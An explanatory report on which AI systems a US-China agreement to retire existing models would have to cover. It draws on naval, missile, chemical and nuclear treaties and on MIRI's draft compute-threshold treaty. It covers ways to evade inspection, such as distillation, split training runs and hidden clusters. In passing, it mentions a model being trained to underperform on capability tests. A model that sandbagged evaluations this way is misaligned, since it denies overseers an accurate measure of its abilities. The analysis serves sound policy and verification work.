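# Which AI systems an international dismantlement agreement would have to cover

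## What a dismantlement agreement is and what its scope clause must do

Under a dismantlement agreement, states retire AI systems they already have. Under a halt, which is the better-known idea, states promise not to build new and more capable ones. No state has signed a dismantlement agreement, so the evidence on how one might work comes from draft treaties for a halt, existing AI laws, the history of arms control, and experiments on models.

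In the usual version of a dismantlement agreement, two rival powers each have national AI systems that the other regards as a threat, and neither will give up its own unless the other does the same. They might switch the systems off, or replace them with a successor they design together, so that neither has to do without advanced AI or depend on its rival's. AI 2027, a forecast written as a story about a race between an American company called OpenBrain and a Chinese one called DeepCent, contains a well-known version of this bargain, in which a jointly designed system replaces the national ones. Because it is fiction, it is weak evidence on whether two real governments could keep such a bargain.

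Any version of the agreement needs a scope clause that states which systems it covers and which it exempts. The clause would clearly have to cover the two powers' flagship models. It is much less clear what should happen to older models, small models, models for a single kind of task such as predicting protein structures, and models that a company published years ago for anyone to download. Scope matters more if the agreement includes a jointly designed successor, because a party that secretly kept a capable system of its own would enter the new arrangement with the advantage that both sides had agreed to give up.

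### Weights, training compute and copies

A current AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. A developer starts with random weights and feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token, and the training program measures how far off the prediction was and adjusts the weights so that the next prediction is slightly better. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold whatever the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

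Engineers measure the work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. The total that goes into training a model is its training compute, and a rule of thumb gives its approximate size:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

("Parameters" is another word for weights, often used when counting them.) The 6 is the sum of two steps. Passing one token through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice that, another 4. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^23 in AI 2027. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one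 token, and for those the calculation includes only the parameters in use.

After the first large training run, developers continue with post-training, which includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the program rewards success. Post-training can add skills, and it can also teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or remove that habit. Two systems with the same original weights may therefore differ substantially in what they will do for a user, so a scope clause has to settle whether a modified copy of a retired model counts as the same model.

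Running a finished model to get outputs is called inference. It takes only the forward pass, about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the 70-billion-parameter model uses around 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. It would have to generate some 45 trillion tokens before inference had used as much compute as training. A party therefore needs far less hardware to keep using a forbidden model on a modest scale than it needed to train it.

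Distillation causes the most trouble for a scope clause. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller or weaker model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model writes 10 billion tokens of worked answers, and a developer trains an existing 8-billion-parameter model on them. Writing the answers takes about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP and the student's extra training about 4.8 × 10^20, which together is less than a three-thousandth of the compute used to train the teacher. The student also needed its own initial training, but the developer may have done that long before or downloaded a model that somebody else had published. The student may keep much of what made the teacher dangerous, and a limit on model size or training compute could easily miss it.

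### Why retiring systems is different from halting them

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition to restrict large training runs and some kinds of research, while people could go on using existing models. They think that parties could verify the limits on training because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and developing the most advanced models takes thousands of them. Inspectors would look for large concentrations of hardware and check what it is being used for.

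Under a dismantlement agreement, inspectors have to look for files containing model weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive or in the combined memory of two Nvidia H100 chips. If a party deletes the weights in front of foreign observers, it proves only that this copy is gone. Chip monitoring also becomes harder to use. In Scher and colleagues' scheme, monitors first distinguish training new models from running existing ones (inference), which may continue. If the parties have promised to retire some existing models and keep others, inference itself may be a violation, and monitors would have to work out which model the chips are running.

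In one respect, though, retirement is easier than a halt. The drafters of a halt have to guess how dangerous a model would be before anyone has trained it. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they set the limits low. An existing model can be tested, its developer has records of what it did in use, and outsiders may have spent months probing it. The parties to a dismantlement agreement could in principle sort systems by demonstrated capability, provided that each side gives the other enough access to run the tests and nobody improves a system by post-training after it has passed.

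The parties would also have to agree on what retiring a system means. They could delete the weights, lock them away under joint seal, or just stop running the model. Deletion looks safest, but it would leave investigators without the old model if they later wanted to judge whether a suspicious small model had learned from it. A sealed copy would allow that comparison, but a government that regretted the agreement could unseal it.

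Retiring AI systems also takes away tools that companies, hospitals, laboratories and armed forces may already depend on, whereas a halt blocks products that nobody has yet. These users will press for exemptions while negotiators are still drafting the scope clause.

### Two ways to get the scope wrong

A scope clause can miss systems that are dangerous, and it can sweep in systems that are harmless.

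The first error is worse between rivals than in ordinary regulation, where a safety regulator who misses a dangerous product has usually overlooked or misjudged it. A state that has just given up its best systems has a motive to look for whatever the clause fails to cover, and good reason to suspect that its rival is looking too. Even a gap that neither side exploits can do damage, because each has to allow for the chance that the other has exploited it.

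Covering harmless systems to be safe is cautious only up to a point. Scher and colleagues accept the loss of beneficial AI capabilities as a drawback of their plan, arguing that the danger of setting limits too high justifies it. But each extra system in scope must also be declared, found and inspected, possibly on the premises of a firm or hospital that has nothing to do with the rivalry. Inspectors who must account for a great many harmless models have less time for the few that matter. Governments will also find it harder to defend an agreement at home if it bans software that people can see is harmless.

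With any given measure, moving the threshold to miss fewer dangerous models means covering more harmless ones, and vice versa. For example, lowering a compute threshold (a limit set in training compute) would cover more of the small dangerous models, but also many more small harmless ones. Only a better measure reduces both errors at once. A single threshold may also burden two powers very differently if one relies on a few enormous models and the other on many smaller ones. Each would then have reason to argue for the number that suits it.

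### Four questions for any proposed line

The same four questions make it possible to compare very different ways of drawing the line.

1. Does the line track danger? Training compute is a stand-in. Models that took more of it tend to be more capable, but a model for weather forecasting and a model that can help with a cyberattack might take the same amount. A capability threshold, which is a limit set by what a model can do in tests, comes closer to the thing the parties fear. It then depends on how good the tests are, and on whether a developer has taught the model to do badly on them.

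2. Can a rival check it? A line that only the owner of a system can apply is of little use between governments that distrust each other. Every method of inspection has a verification floor, the smallest activity or system that the other party could expect to detect. A limit set below that floor rests on trust, however sensible it is as a measure of danger. Training compute does fairly well here when the runs are large, because an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Capability tests need access to the very models that a government would least like to show.

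3. How does it age? Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computing. Scher and colleagues expect that models trained at their proposed limit will be more capable by the time a treaty takes effect than models trained at that scale today, "potentially much more". A fixed number thus grows more permissive every year unless someone has the authority to lower it. A line drawn by date, exempting every legacy model (one that existed when the agreement took effect), has a different weakness, since better post-training may later get abilities out of an old model that nobody saw in it at the time.

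4. Can a party build just under it? A developer who knows the limit can design a system to stop short of it, or split the work into parts that each stay below. Distillation is the clearest route, since the expensive training may lie in the past and the student's own total can be very small. What matters is how much danger fits into the space under the line.

A scope clause may meet one requirement well and another badly. In an agreement between rivals, a clause that is hard to verify is probably the hardest to make up for elsewhere. The agreement can include a procedure for revising a clause that ages poorly, but if neither side can check the other's compliance, both will want to hold something back.

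### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China are the obvious candidates for such an agreement, and in 2026 they added AI to their trade consultations. They held the first AI dialogue under that arrangement in September, China's commerce ministry announced (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). After Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to hold the talks regularly and to open a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for the technology (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same two results but uses the term artificial intelligence. According to both accounts, the next exchange was to take place by the end of November.

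Even the incident channel has a small scope problem, because the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what each side would have to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

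In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This is the item on the public agenda most relevant to a scope clause, because a capability threshold would need tests that both governments accept.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese side reported a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent then told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human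 control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date of the exchange due in November as the 27th, and Caixin's opinion article of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still treated it as upcoming. News reports from late November give no outcome.

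No dismantlement agreement is under negotiation. The specialists who spoke to VOA did not expect the two powers to discuss comprehensive AI governance, let alone dismantlement. The same article reports that Chris McGuire, a former US official who spoke on a Council on Foreign Relations panel, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Scher and colleagues concede that the political will is lacking even for their proposed halt, which would leave existing models in use.

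## How earlier disarmament treaties decided what had to go

States have several times agreed to give up weapons they already had, and the UN Security Council has occasionally ordered a state to do so. Each time, someone had to specify which weapons. In 1922 the main naval powers listed battleships by name. In 1991 the Security Council set a maximum range for Iraq's missiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals according to what their owner intends to do with them. The nuclear test bans of 1963 and 1974 are the best examples of negotiators fitting a limit to what instruments can detect, though they eliminated no weapons.

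### Ships by name: the Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, then the most powerful warships) at great expense. In February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to stop, and to scrap much of what they had. Article II of the *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (published by HM Stationery Office, 1924) let each power keep the capital ships on an attached list, and required the United States, the British Empire and Japan to dispose of all their others, "built or building". The five powers kept 70 ships under these lists: 22 British, 18 American, and ten each for Japan, France and Italy. Separate tables name the ships to be scrapped, and the American table starts with 28, of which 13 were still under construction.

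The ban did not depend on a complete inventory of what had to go, because the first list named the ships that could stay and any battleship a government failed to mention was illegal by default. Japan also accepted a smaller fleet than the United States and Britain. It could have up to 315,000 tons of replacement ships, while they could have 525,000 tons each. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the Japanese navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, recognised that this could still benefit Japan because the Americans would have to cut their fleet in return.

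The owner of an unlisted ship had to scrap it in two stages. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, the owner had to remove or destroy its guns, ammunition, range-finders and other fighting equipment. Within eighteen months, the owner had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to the ships they kept, but with a few exceptions they could not change the side armour or the calibre of the main guns. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on post-training a permitted model to give it new abilities.

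The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 covered smaller warships by limiting their tonnage and guns instead of listing them by name. Each could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches in calibre, and any new ship above either limit counted as a capital ship. The five navies had measured tonnage in different ways, so the treaty set one definition for new ships, which included crew, stores and ammunition but not fuel, and let existing ships keep their old figures. The limits allowed for Britain's largest existing cruisers, which were slightly smaller and carried 7.5-inch guns. But the treaty did not limit how many ships a navy could build under these limits. Within a few years all five navies were building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, which naval historians call treaty cruisers. Some were well over the tonnage limit, such as Italy's Zara class at more than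 11,000 tons.

In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London to limit the total tonnage of cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches. Japan then built the Mogami-class cruisers, each with fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches. At the end of the decade, after leaving the treaty system, Japan replaced those guns with 8-inch ones. This looks similar to what a developer could do with an AI model by getting it through an inspection and then adding dangerous abilities through post-training.

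The 1922 treaty set its tightest rules for capital ships, the weapon that had mattered most in the last war, and gave aircraft carriers, which would matter most in the next, an exemption that probably looked minor. Carriers were still a novelty, and the treaty classed all existing ones as "experimental" so that navies could replace them at any age. Each power could also convert two capital ships due for scrapping into carriers. The United States saved the Lexington and the Saratoga this way, and Japan saved the Akagi and the Kaga, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The definition of a carrier began at 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the Ryūjō to come in below it. By 1930 the negotiators had noticed the gap, and the London text, which appears in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, limits the guns on carriers of 10,000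 tons or less.

A dismantlement agreement could copy the form of Article II by naming the few models that may stay and requiring the parties to retire all others of the same class. This suits software better than a list of forbidden models would, because engineers can compute a short fingerprint, or hash, from a file of weights, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different hash. A party could get a forbidden model off a blacklist by training it for another minute, but a permitted model changed in the same way would no longer match the list and would be illegal. The agreement would still have to define "the same class", and the parties would have to expect models built to fall just outside that definition, as treaty cruisers fell just outside the definition of a capital ship.

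The 1922 naval treaty's method of counting ships would not work for AI models. The treaty had no inspectors. The powers only told each other the names, dates and dimensions of new ships, and this was more or less enough, because a battleship takes years to build and can only be in one place at a time. Navies did understate tonnage, but they could hardly hide an extra battleship. With AI models, a hash can identify a model but can't show how many copies exist or where they are.

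### A range limit: Iraq and the Al Samoud 2

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council passed Resolution 687, which imposed disarmament terms on a defeated Iraq. An Iraqi document, *Factual Report on the Implementation by Iraq of Its Obligations*, paraphrases the resolution as requiring Iraq to give up ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 km, their major parts, and the plants for making and repairing them. The range limit is close to a capability threshold, since it concerns what a missile can do.

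Range is a fairly good but imperfect measure of danger, because it determines which cities a missile can reach. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, pointed out that a missile just under the limit could hit targets throughout Kuwait and into Jordan and Turkey if Iraq moved it close enough to the border. Range is also easy to change, since the same missile flies further with a lighter warhead, or with bigger fuel tanks and a longer burn.

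Inspectors therefore added limits on things they could measure on the ground. In 1994 the head of UNSCOM, the first UN inspection body in Iraq, sent Iraq a letter telling it to keep its missiles under 600 mm in diameter. A second letter, in 1997, banned using engines from certain surface-to-air missiles in ballistic missiles. Inspectors had judged that Iraq could not fit a nuclear warhead on a missile narrower than 600 mm, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, and the warhead Iraq was designing before the war called for 800 mm. Diameter also has some effect on range, because the volume of a tank of a given length grows with the square of its diameter. Going from 500 to 760 mm makes room for about 2.3 times as much propellant.

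Iraq made that change while the inspectors were away. They had left at the end of 1998 and returned in November 2002 as a new body, UNMOVIC, under Hans Blix. Blix (2003) reported in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003* that a new liquid-fuelled missile, the Al Samoud 2, was 760 mm wide and had flown up to 183 km in tests. A solid-fuelled missile, the Al Fatah, had reached 161 km. Iraq had declared both as permitted and told the inspectors that the finished versions would stay under 150 km. Blix thought both might well be prohibited, but he wanted a technical review before ruling and asked Iraq to stop the test flights.

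Missile experts from seven countries, including Russia and China, met in New York on 11 and 12 February, according to *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits*. Using data supplied by Iraq, they agreed unanimously that both declared variants of the Al Samoud 2 could exceed the 150 km limit. On that basis Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, declared the missile prohibited. The ruling was based on the range the missile could reach, regardless of the range Iraq promised for the final version. In a later briefing, reproduced by Al-Bab, Blix told the Council that Iraqi officials had tried in talks to persuade the inspectors that the missile was within the limit.

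The experts wanted more data on the Al Fatah, but the inspectors left Iraq before they could get it, so there was never a ruling on a missile that had flown beyond the range limit. The diameter rule would not have prohibited it either, because UNMOVIC's *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003) gives its diameter as 500 mm, well within what the rule allowed. The rule could also prohibit a design change made for an innocent purpose. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes how Iraqi engineers widened an earlier missile to correct its unstable flight, then had to narrow it again because of the 1994 letter.

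Another limit barred solid-propellant mixers that held more than 210 litres. Iraq complied by building several new mixers within the limit and filling large motors in stages, with five batches for one Al Fatah motor. UNMOVIC noted that Iraq still had trouble making good motors this way, largely because its raw materials varied in quality, so the limit did slow the work down. A developer could split up a training run in the same way to stay under a compute threshold.

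Iraq began destroying the missiles on 1 March 2003 with inspectors watching. By 17 March it had destroyed 72 missiles and 47 warheads, according to a joint press statement on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) website (2003). The inspectors withdrew that week, just before the American-led invasion. UNMOVIC's next report, summarised in the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, listed 25 missiles still to be destroyed and 74 warheads already destroyed. The UN's own figures did not quite agree, even though the weapons were physical objects and inspectors were on site.

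According to the IAEA statement, the inspectors at one site erased the software for calculating launch settings from a command vehicle. This is a closer parallel to AI than the missiles are. Erasing the software, like deleting a model's weights, did not rule out other copies.

#### Destruction without witnesses

Iraq had also destroyed many weapons on its own in 1991, which caused years of trouble. For instance, it declared that it had produced about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all, but it could offer little evidence of how much it had produced and none that convinced inspectors it had destroyed it. An Iraqi air force document indicated that the country had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but Iraq had declared 19,500. Blix told the Council that the missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, which inspectors had to treat as unaccounted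 for.

After the invasion, nobody found stockpiles. In a later history of the inspections, the United Nations (2006) concluded that Iraq had apparently declared the vast majority of the chemical weapons it had left in 1991 and destroyed them under supervision. But Iraq had also destroyed weapons without supervision, which left doubts about the rest. The United Nations warned that when a country also hides or destroys its records, some questions may never be answered satisfactorily. Blix contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which chose to give up its nuclear weapons and won the world's confidence by cooperating fully with inspectors for two years.

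A government that privately deleted its AI models before an agreement took effect, even in good faith, would find it at least as hard as Iraq did to prove what it had destroyed, because Iraq had bomb casings to dig up and soil to sample. The parties would do better to forbid early deletion and to preserve training logs and records of who held copies. Good records would not prove that no other copy exists, but investigators could check a declaration against them.

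### The owner's purpose: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, covers technology that ordinary industry also depends on. Iraq's chemical weapons programme, for example, operated behind a State Establishment for Pesticide Production. According to the United Nations history, this was a convincing cover because pesticide makers at the time used much the same technology, equipment and raw materials. A ban on everything that could contribute to a chemical weapon would have closed a good part of the chemical industry.

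Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical, or any precursor from which one could be made, is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and domestic law enforcement. The definition separately covers munitions and equipment designed for chemical warfare.

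The Convention also has an annex that lists chemicals in three schedules. The schedules govern declarations and inspections, though people often mistake them for the ban itself. Schedule 1 contains agents such as sarin and mustard gas, which have hardly any civilian use, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene. A state must declare a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of one of them a year, but routine inspections apply only to plants that make more than 200 tonnes. Chlorine is not on any schedule, because every industrial country makes huge amounts of it. A state that uses chlorine as a weapon still breaks the Convention, and international investigators have found Syrian forces responsible for doing so.

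Novichok agents tested this arrangement because the schedules did not include them when the Convention took effect. Soviet chemists had developed these nerve agents in secret late in the Cold War. In March 2018 somebody used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The agent was already a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, so anyone who made it as a weapon was in breach of the Convention even though it was not on the schedules. In November 2019 the member states added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, their first additions to the schedules. The change took effect in June 2020 and brought the agents under the strictest rules for holding and declaring chemicals.

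This two-layer design may be the most useful lesson from the older treaties. A scope clause could ban a broad category of dangerous systems and use a compute threshold only to decide which ones the parties must declare and open to inspection. A small model distilled from a larger one would then be illegal if it had the forbidden abilities, even though inspectors would be unlikely to find it. If a party learned of such a model from a defector, it could point to a violation, and its rival could not reply that the model was below the compute threshold.

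The purpose test transfers less well to AI. In chemistry, quantity often reveals the purpose, because testing gas masks does not require ten tonnes of sarin. A general-purpose AI model can sort hospital records and look for weaknesses in a power grid from a single copy of the weights, so there is no suspicious quantity to find, except perhaps more inference hardware than the declared use would need. Between rivals, it seems safer to define the broad ban by what a system can do and to consider the owner's stated purpose only for narrow exemptions, if the parties want any.

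The Convention also has special rules for old weapons, because farmers and builders in Europe still dig up gas shells from the world wars. Chemical weapons made before 1925 count as old automatically, while those made from 1925 to 1946 count only if they are too deteriorated to use. The state that finds old weapons still has to declare and get rid of them, but it can treat the oldest as toxic waste. A separate exception lets a state leave alone weapons it buried on its own territory before 1977, if they are still buried, and weapons it dumped at sea before 1985.

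For the second group, age alone is not enough, and the drafters also asked whether the weapon still worked. This was sensible even for chemical weapons, which generally decay. The United Nations history warned that some of Iraq's leftover munitions, if any existed, might still contain fairly pure mustard agent, depending on their type and storage. Model weights do not decay, so an exemption for existing AI models would need a justification other than age.

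### What instruments could detect: the nuclear test bans

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections mattered, but inspectors could also use them to spy. In *Proving the Negative*, a comparison of nuclear verification with AI, Daley (2026) argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than the results of a technical calculation.

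Talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests failed. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 covered tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could generally detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive inspection. The treaty ended the three countries' tests in the open air, but the United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

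In 1974 they tried a limit on size. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, neither country could test a weapon underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismologists estimate yield from the size of the tremor, using a relation of roughly this form:

magnitude ≈ a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant a depends on the rock around the explosion. If analysts set it 0.3 too low, they overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like one of 375. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought the Americans had not properly accounted for the difference in rock between Nevada and the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The two governments had expected some problems like this and had agreed that one or two slight, unintended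 breaches a year would not count as violations.

The 1974 treaty limiting nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons did not enter into force until 1990. In 1988, American and Soviet teams measured explosions at each other's test sites, and their governments then wrote a new protocol providing for on-site measurement of the larger tests. The 1974 limit did not cover "peaceful" explosions, such as those used to dig canals, but an explosion that can dig a canal can also serve as a weapon test. In 1976 the two governments therefore signed a second treaty that applied the same limit to individual peaceful explosions. Exempting an AI system because of its civilian use would raise much the same difficulty if the system could do military work without modification.

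Daley considers large training runs the nearest AI parallel, since a rival has a reasonable chance of noticing one before the model is finished. His example is an agreement under which the US and China would declare in advance every run above a compute threshold. He expects monitoring to cause the same trouble as the 1963 inspections. Records of how a country uses its chips may also reveal how quickly it can mobilise them and which sites are used for national security work. If the country withholds data for that reason, the other side becomes more suspicious and demands more access. Better analysis tools can make this worse, because they let the monitoring side infer more secrets from the same records.

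One important difference is that a kiloton is the same amount of energy today as in 1974, whereas a fixed compute threshold allows more capable systems over time. Daley therefore treats training compute as a temporary stand-in that the parties would have to revise. The second difference matters more for retirement. Every nuclear test shakes the ground, but an existing model has already gone through training, its detectable stage, and a stored copy gives off no signal. Daley makes the related point that detecting a forbidden training run after somebody has copied the model still provides information, but comes too late to serve as a warning.

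Joint experiments are easier to copy. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 comprehensive test ban treaty, which shows that technical work can start well before governments agree on terms. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. Researchers could use such experiments to find out how small a model an inspector can detect. Small models may well fall below that limit, and negotiators in a hurry might leave them out of the agreement, as the negotiators of the 1963 test ban left out underground tests.

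## A draft treaty that draws the line by training compute

The fullest draft of an AI treaty, the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues, would limit training runs by size, much as the 1974 test ban limited nuclear explosions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the draft in November 2025 as fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Its main limits are on training compute, backed up by a limit on undeclared hardware. Scher and colleagues describe the figures as best guesses, included to make the text feel concrete. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, gives the same figures.

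### The bands

Under the draft, anyone may carry out a training run of up to 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. Runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception for a use such as medical technology.

A developer planning a run between those two numbers has to report it beforehand and hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities.

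The draft sets a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that predates the agreement.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train on about 210 billion tokens, and 10^24 FLOP is enough for about 21 trillion. GPT-3, which took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, would fall in the middle band.

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters. This includes the first large run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play, and any large search for good training settings that updates the parameters. But the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Ten runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each would total 9 × 10^22 FLOP, but none would be large enough to require a report. A strict inspector might treat them as one run, but the developer could disagree.

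### How the draft counts FLOP

Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and developers increasingly train in 8 bits because it is cheaper. If a treaty counted each 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, a developer could halve the official size of a training run by switching from 16 bits to 8.

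The draft therefore counts the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. It does not specify how to convert. If the conversion is proportional to the number of bits, a run of 10^24 8-bit operations still counts as 10^24, while a run of 6 × 10^23 32-bit operations counts as 1.2 × 10^24 and exceeds the limit.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), defined FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, that definition leaves out most of the arithmetic in modern training.

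### The hardware rule

Inspectors can't watch every computer, so the draft also limits how much hardware anyone may keep without monitoring. Parties must declare every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips and keep it in a monitored facility, though its owner can keep ownership and continue using it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university lab might have.

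The limit for a cluster is 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the capacity of 16 H100 chips at 989 trillion each. Scher and colleagues added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, or 80 per chip, to make it harder to spread an illegal run over several small clusters. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on the same job over any connection. The threshold is 25 gigabits because that is faster than an internet connection outside a data centre. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the capacity limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it.

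The hardware limit and the training limits fit together through a short calculation. In 8 bits an H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and the authors assume that a training run gets half of that in practice:

16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

With 16-bit numbers and the same 50% utilisation, both times double. Scher and colleagues repeat the calculation for other cluster sizes in an appendix, which shows how quickly a larger hidden cluster would become a problem.

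| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years |

An undeclared cluster of 16 chips could therefore pass the reporting limit in a week and match GPT-3's training compute in under eight months. Both would be violations, and inspectors might well miss them. The draft relies on the times in the second column, since few people would run a small cluster for two years to break the law.

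A lower hardware limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that authorities could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They mention eight chips as a possible later limit.

The draft is also inconsistent about timing. Article V gives parties 120 days to find and declare all covered clusters, but in the appendix, authorities aren't expected to register clusters of around 16 chips until the second year. By then, a cluster that had been training since the first day could have completed much of the computation for a banned training run.

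### Why compute, and why these numbers

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by capability. They chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, and they want to prevent dangerous models from being created. Compute is also comparatively easy to define and measure.

They put the ban at 10^24 because that was slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model trained with about 3 × 10^24. They did not expect models below the line to be dangerous with the methods of the time, but they wanted a margin in case methods improved. They set the lower threshold at 10^22 because models at that level had so far appeared harmless, and because they thought a hobbyist would be unlikely to cross it by accident.

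Setting a limit below what states already have is normal in disarmament. The MIRI draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty and the 1991 START treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. But those treaties also made the parties give up what they had above the limit, while the MIRI draft applies its 10^24 limit only to new training runs.

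The technical body can propose new thresholds as the technology changes, and it may test models from the permitted bands to learn what a given amount of compute can produce. The United States and China are the only initial members of the Executive Council above it, and each has a veto. If waiting would be a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. If a new training method made runs of 10^23 FLOP dangerous, the head could ban them the same day, but a government with a veto and a programme of that size could restore the old limit a month later by withholding its consent.

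The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a sister version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which avoids this problem by having a council of 15 states decide by majority vote. Washington and Beijing both seem unlikely to accept being outvoted on which of their own AI programmes are legal. The sister version is also less strict about runs in the middle band, which may go ahead if the agency has not replied within 30 days, and it sets no memory limit for clusters.

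### Earlier drafts

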